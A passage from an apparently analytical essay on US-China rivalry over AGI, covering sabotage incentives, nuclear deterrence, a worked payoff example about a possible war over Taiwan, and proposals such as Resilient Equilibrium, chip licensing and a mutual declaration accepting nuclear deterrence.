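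This result is less pessimistic than it sounds, because it holds only if sabotage is worthwhile. If China stands to lose access to American chips and models, or expects sabotage to gain it only a few weeks, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. In practice, the result therefore depends on how effective sabotage would be, which Root's model can't show.

### When the cost could be nuclear war

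In his 2025 chapter, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed conflict between great powers from a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, into an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can therefore win if it cares more about the issue. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but the United States can't safely invade it and has failed to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

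Fearon concludes that getting AGI first would give a country limited leverage over another nuclear power. He doesn't think decisive new weapons or a shift in global power are likely enough to justify intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks. He is more worried about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, a danger Washington and Beijing share an interest in reducing.

His argument is more reassuring for the Chinese mainland than for China's claim to Taiwan. He expects better surveillance and targeting to favor the defender, because attackers expose themselves when they cross open ground, and China would be the attacker in an invasion of Taiwan. He also thinks AI could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in a war, so the overall effect is uncertain.

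In the numerical example, no shift in power justified a war that cost the declining side 4 or more, because the worst that peace could bring was the loss of the disputed prize, in this case Taiwan. A costlier war could be worthwhile if leaders feared losing more than that. Suppose Beijing believed that its nuclear deterrent would stop working next year, that it would then lose other things worth 10, and that fighting now would prevent this. Peace would be worth 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8 and war now would be worth 5 − c, so war would be worthwhile at any cost c below 13.

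A full nuclear war would probably mean a loss much greater than 13 on this scale, and the whole dispute is worth only 10. But leaders may hope to keep a smaller attack limited. If a nuclear war would mean a loss of 200 and they see a 1 percent chance that sabotage will cause one, the danger adds 2 to the expected loss from sabotage. If they see a 10 percent chance, it adds 20. Fear of nuclear war should therefore deter an invasion or a missile strike on the American mainland much more reliably than it deters a secret cyberattack.

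Beijing would also have safer ways to protect its deterrent than starting a war. For example, Fearon mentions a suggestion that China could put missile submarines in Qinghai Lake, far inland, where American antisubmarine forces couldn't reach them. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if AI improves its chances of success. The more likely danger is a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

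Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, whom Rodriguez interviewed for 80,000 Hours, say that AI could give a state unrivaled power to coerce others if it did undermine nuclear deterrence. That possibility makes it important for Washington to consider how Beijing will interpret work on finding submarines or intercepting missiles, even if that work is unlikely to succeed.

### What could Washington promise?

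Washington has more experience reassuring Beijing about Taiwan than about AI. In 1999 and 2002 it distanced itself from Taiwanese presidents' statements about the island's status, and it could do so again. Beijing can check such assurances against what American officials say, whom they meet and which weapons they sell. Lowering the political risk over Taiwan could also make an AI lead less dangerous, because the lead would be less likely to add to a decline Beijing already faced.

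A U.S. promise about AI would face the commitment problem. The United States could pledge never to use an AI advantage to threaten China's government or permanently separate Taiwan from China. Beijing would most need that pledge if the advantage became decisive, but China could then no longer punish Washington for breaking it, so the pledge would be least believable in that case.

Mazarr tries to reduce this problem with a proposal he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The two countries would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would be open about its intentions and show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that others did not think it planned to subjugate them. It would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling behind, and make its society and AI industry harder to disrupt.

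He admits that promises would not be enough because there is too little trust. The main promise, a pledge not to attack Chinese AI, would help if Beijing expected such an attack, and Burdette and Demelash's finding suggests that this is a reasonable concern. But the pledge would do little about China's likely fear that the United States will simply pull ahead. Restraint in using AI addresses that fear more directly, but Beijing could observe it only while it lasted.

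If the United States disperses and protects its data centers, in line with Mazarr's emphasis on resilience, China has less chance of attacking them successfully and less reason to try. But China also loses a way to punish Washington for breaking its promises. Mueller notes that a country could reassure a rival by deliberately leaving its AI industry vulnerable, though it would have to give up some protection. He thinks the American industry would be hard to make vulnerable enough anyway, because it is large and involves many private companies. Protection seems better, because a promise that depends on staying open to attack could fail badly in a crisis.

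In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend resilience. They want the United States to avoid disaster whoever reaches AGI first, without racing to win or slowing AI down. This could calm American leaders who fear coming second. It would reassure Beijing less, because the strategy includes new capabilities for countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Some of these could end up near Taiwan, where China would see them as a change in the local military balance.

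Mueller expects rivals to judge Washington by its actions when these conflict with its words. He thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. Licensed chip sales could be such a reward, because China would receive something useful every month and the United States could stop the sales if China attacked. But the chips would help China narrow the US lead, and Beijing has so far bought few of them.

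Limits on weapons would be easier to check than limits on models. Washington could restrict the number or range of the AI-enabled drones it sends to Taiwan, and Beijing could watch the deliveries. Software updates would weaken such a limit. Taiwan also needs some of these weapons to deter an invasion. If Mastro is right that Beijing's confidence is now the greater danger, a strict limit could make war more likely.

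A promise about nuclear weapons might be easier for both sides to accept. A report described in an October 2025 RAND newsletter recommended that Washington and Beijing declare their mutual acceptance of strategic nuclear deterrence. It also suggested seeking agreements to limit cyber competition, possibly including a ban on interfering with nuclear command systems. The United States would give up little by making such a declaration if Fearon is right that it can't escape China's deterrent. Beijing would still judge the declaration by what Washington spent on missile defense and on tracking Chinese launchers.

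American leaders could also follow Mueller's recommendation to stop exaggerating what AI will do for their armed forces. Claims that AGI will bring lasting dominance encourage the beliefs that Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous. Stopping would require few resources and would not depend on Beijing trusting a promise. But the government has limited influence over how people see AGI, since AI companies can attract investors by promising dramatic results.
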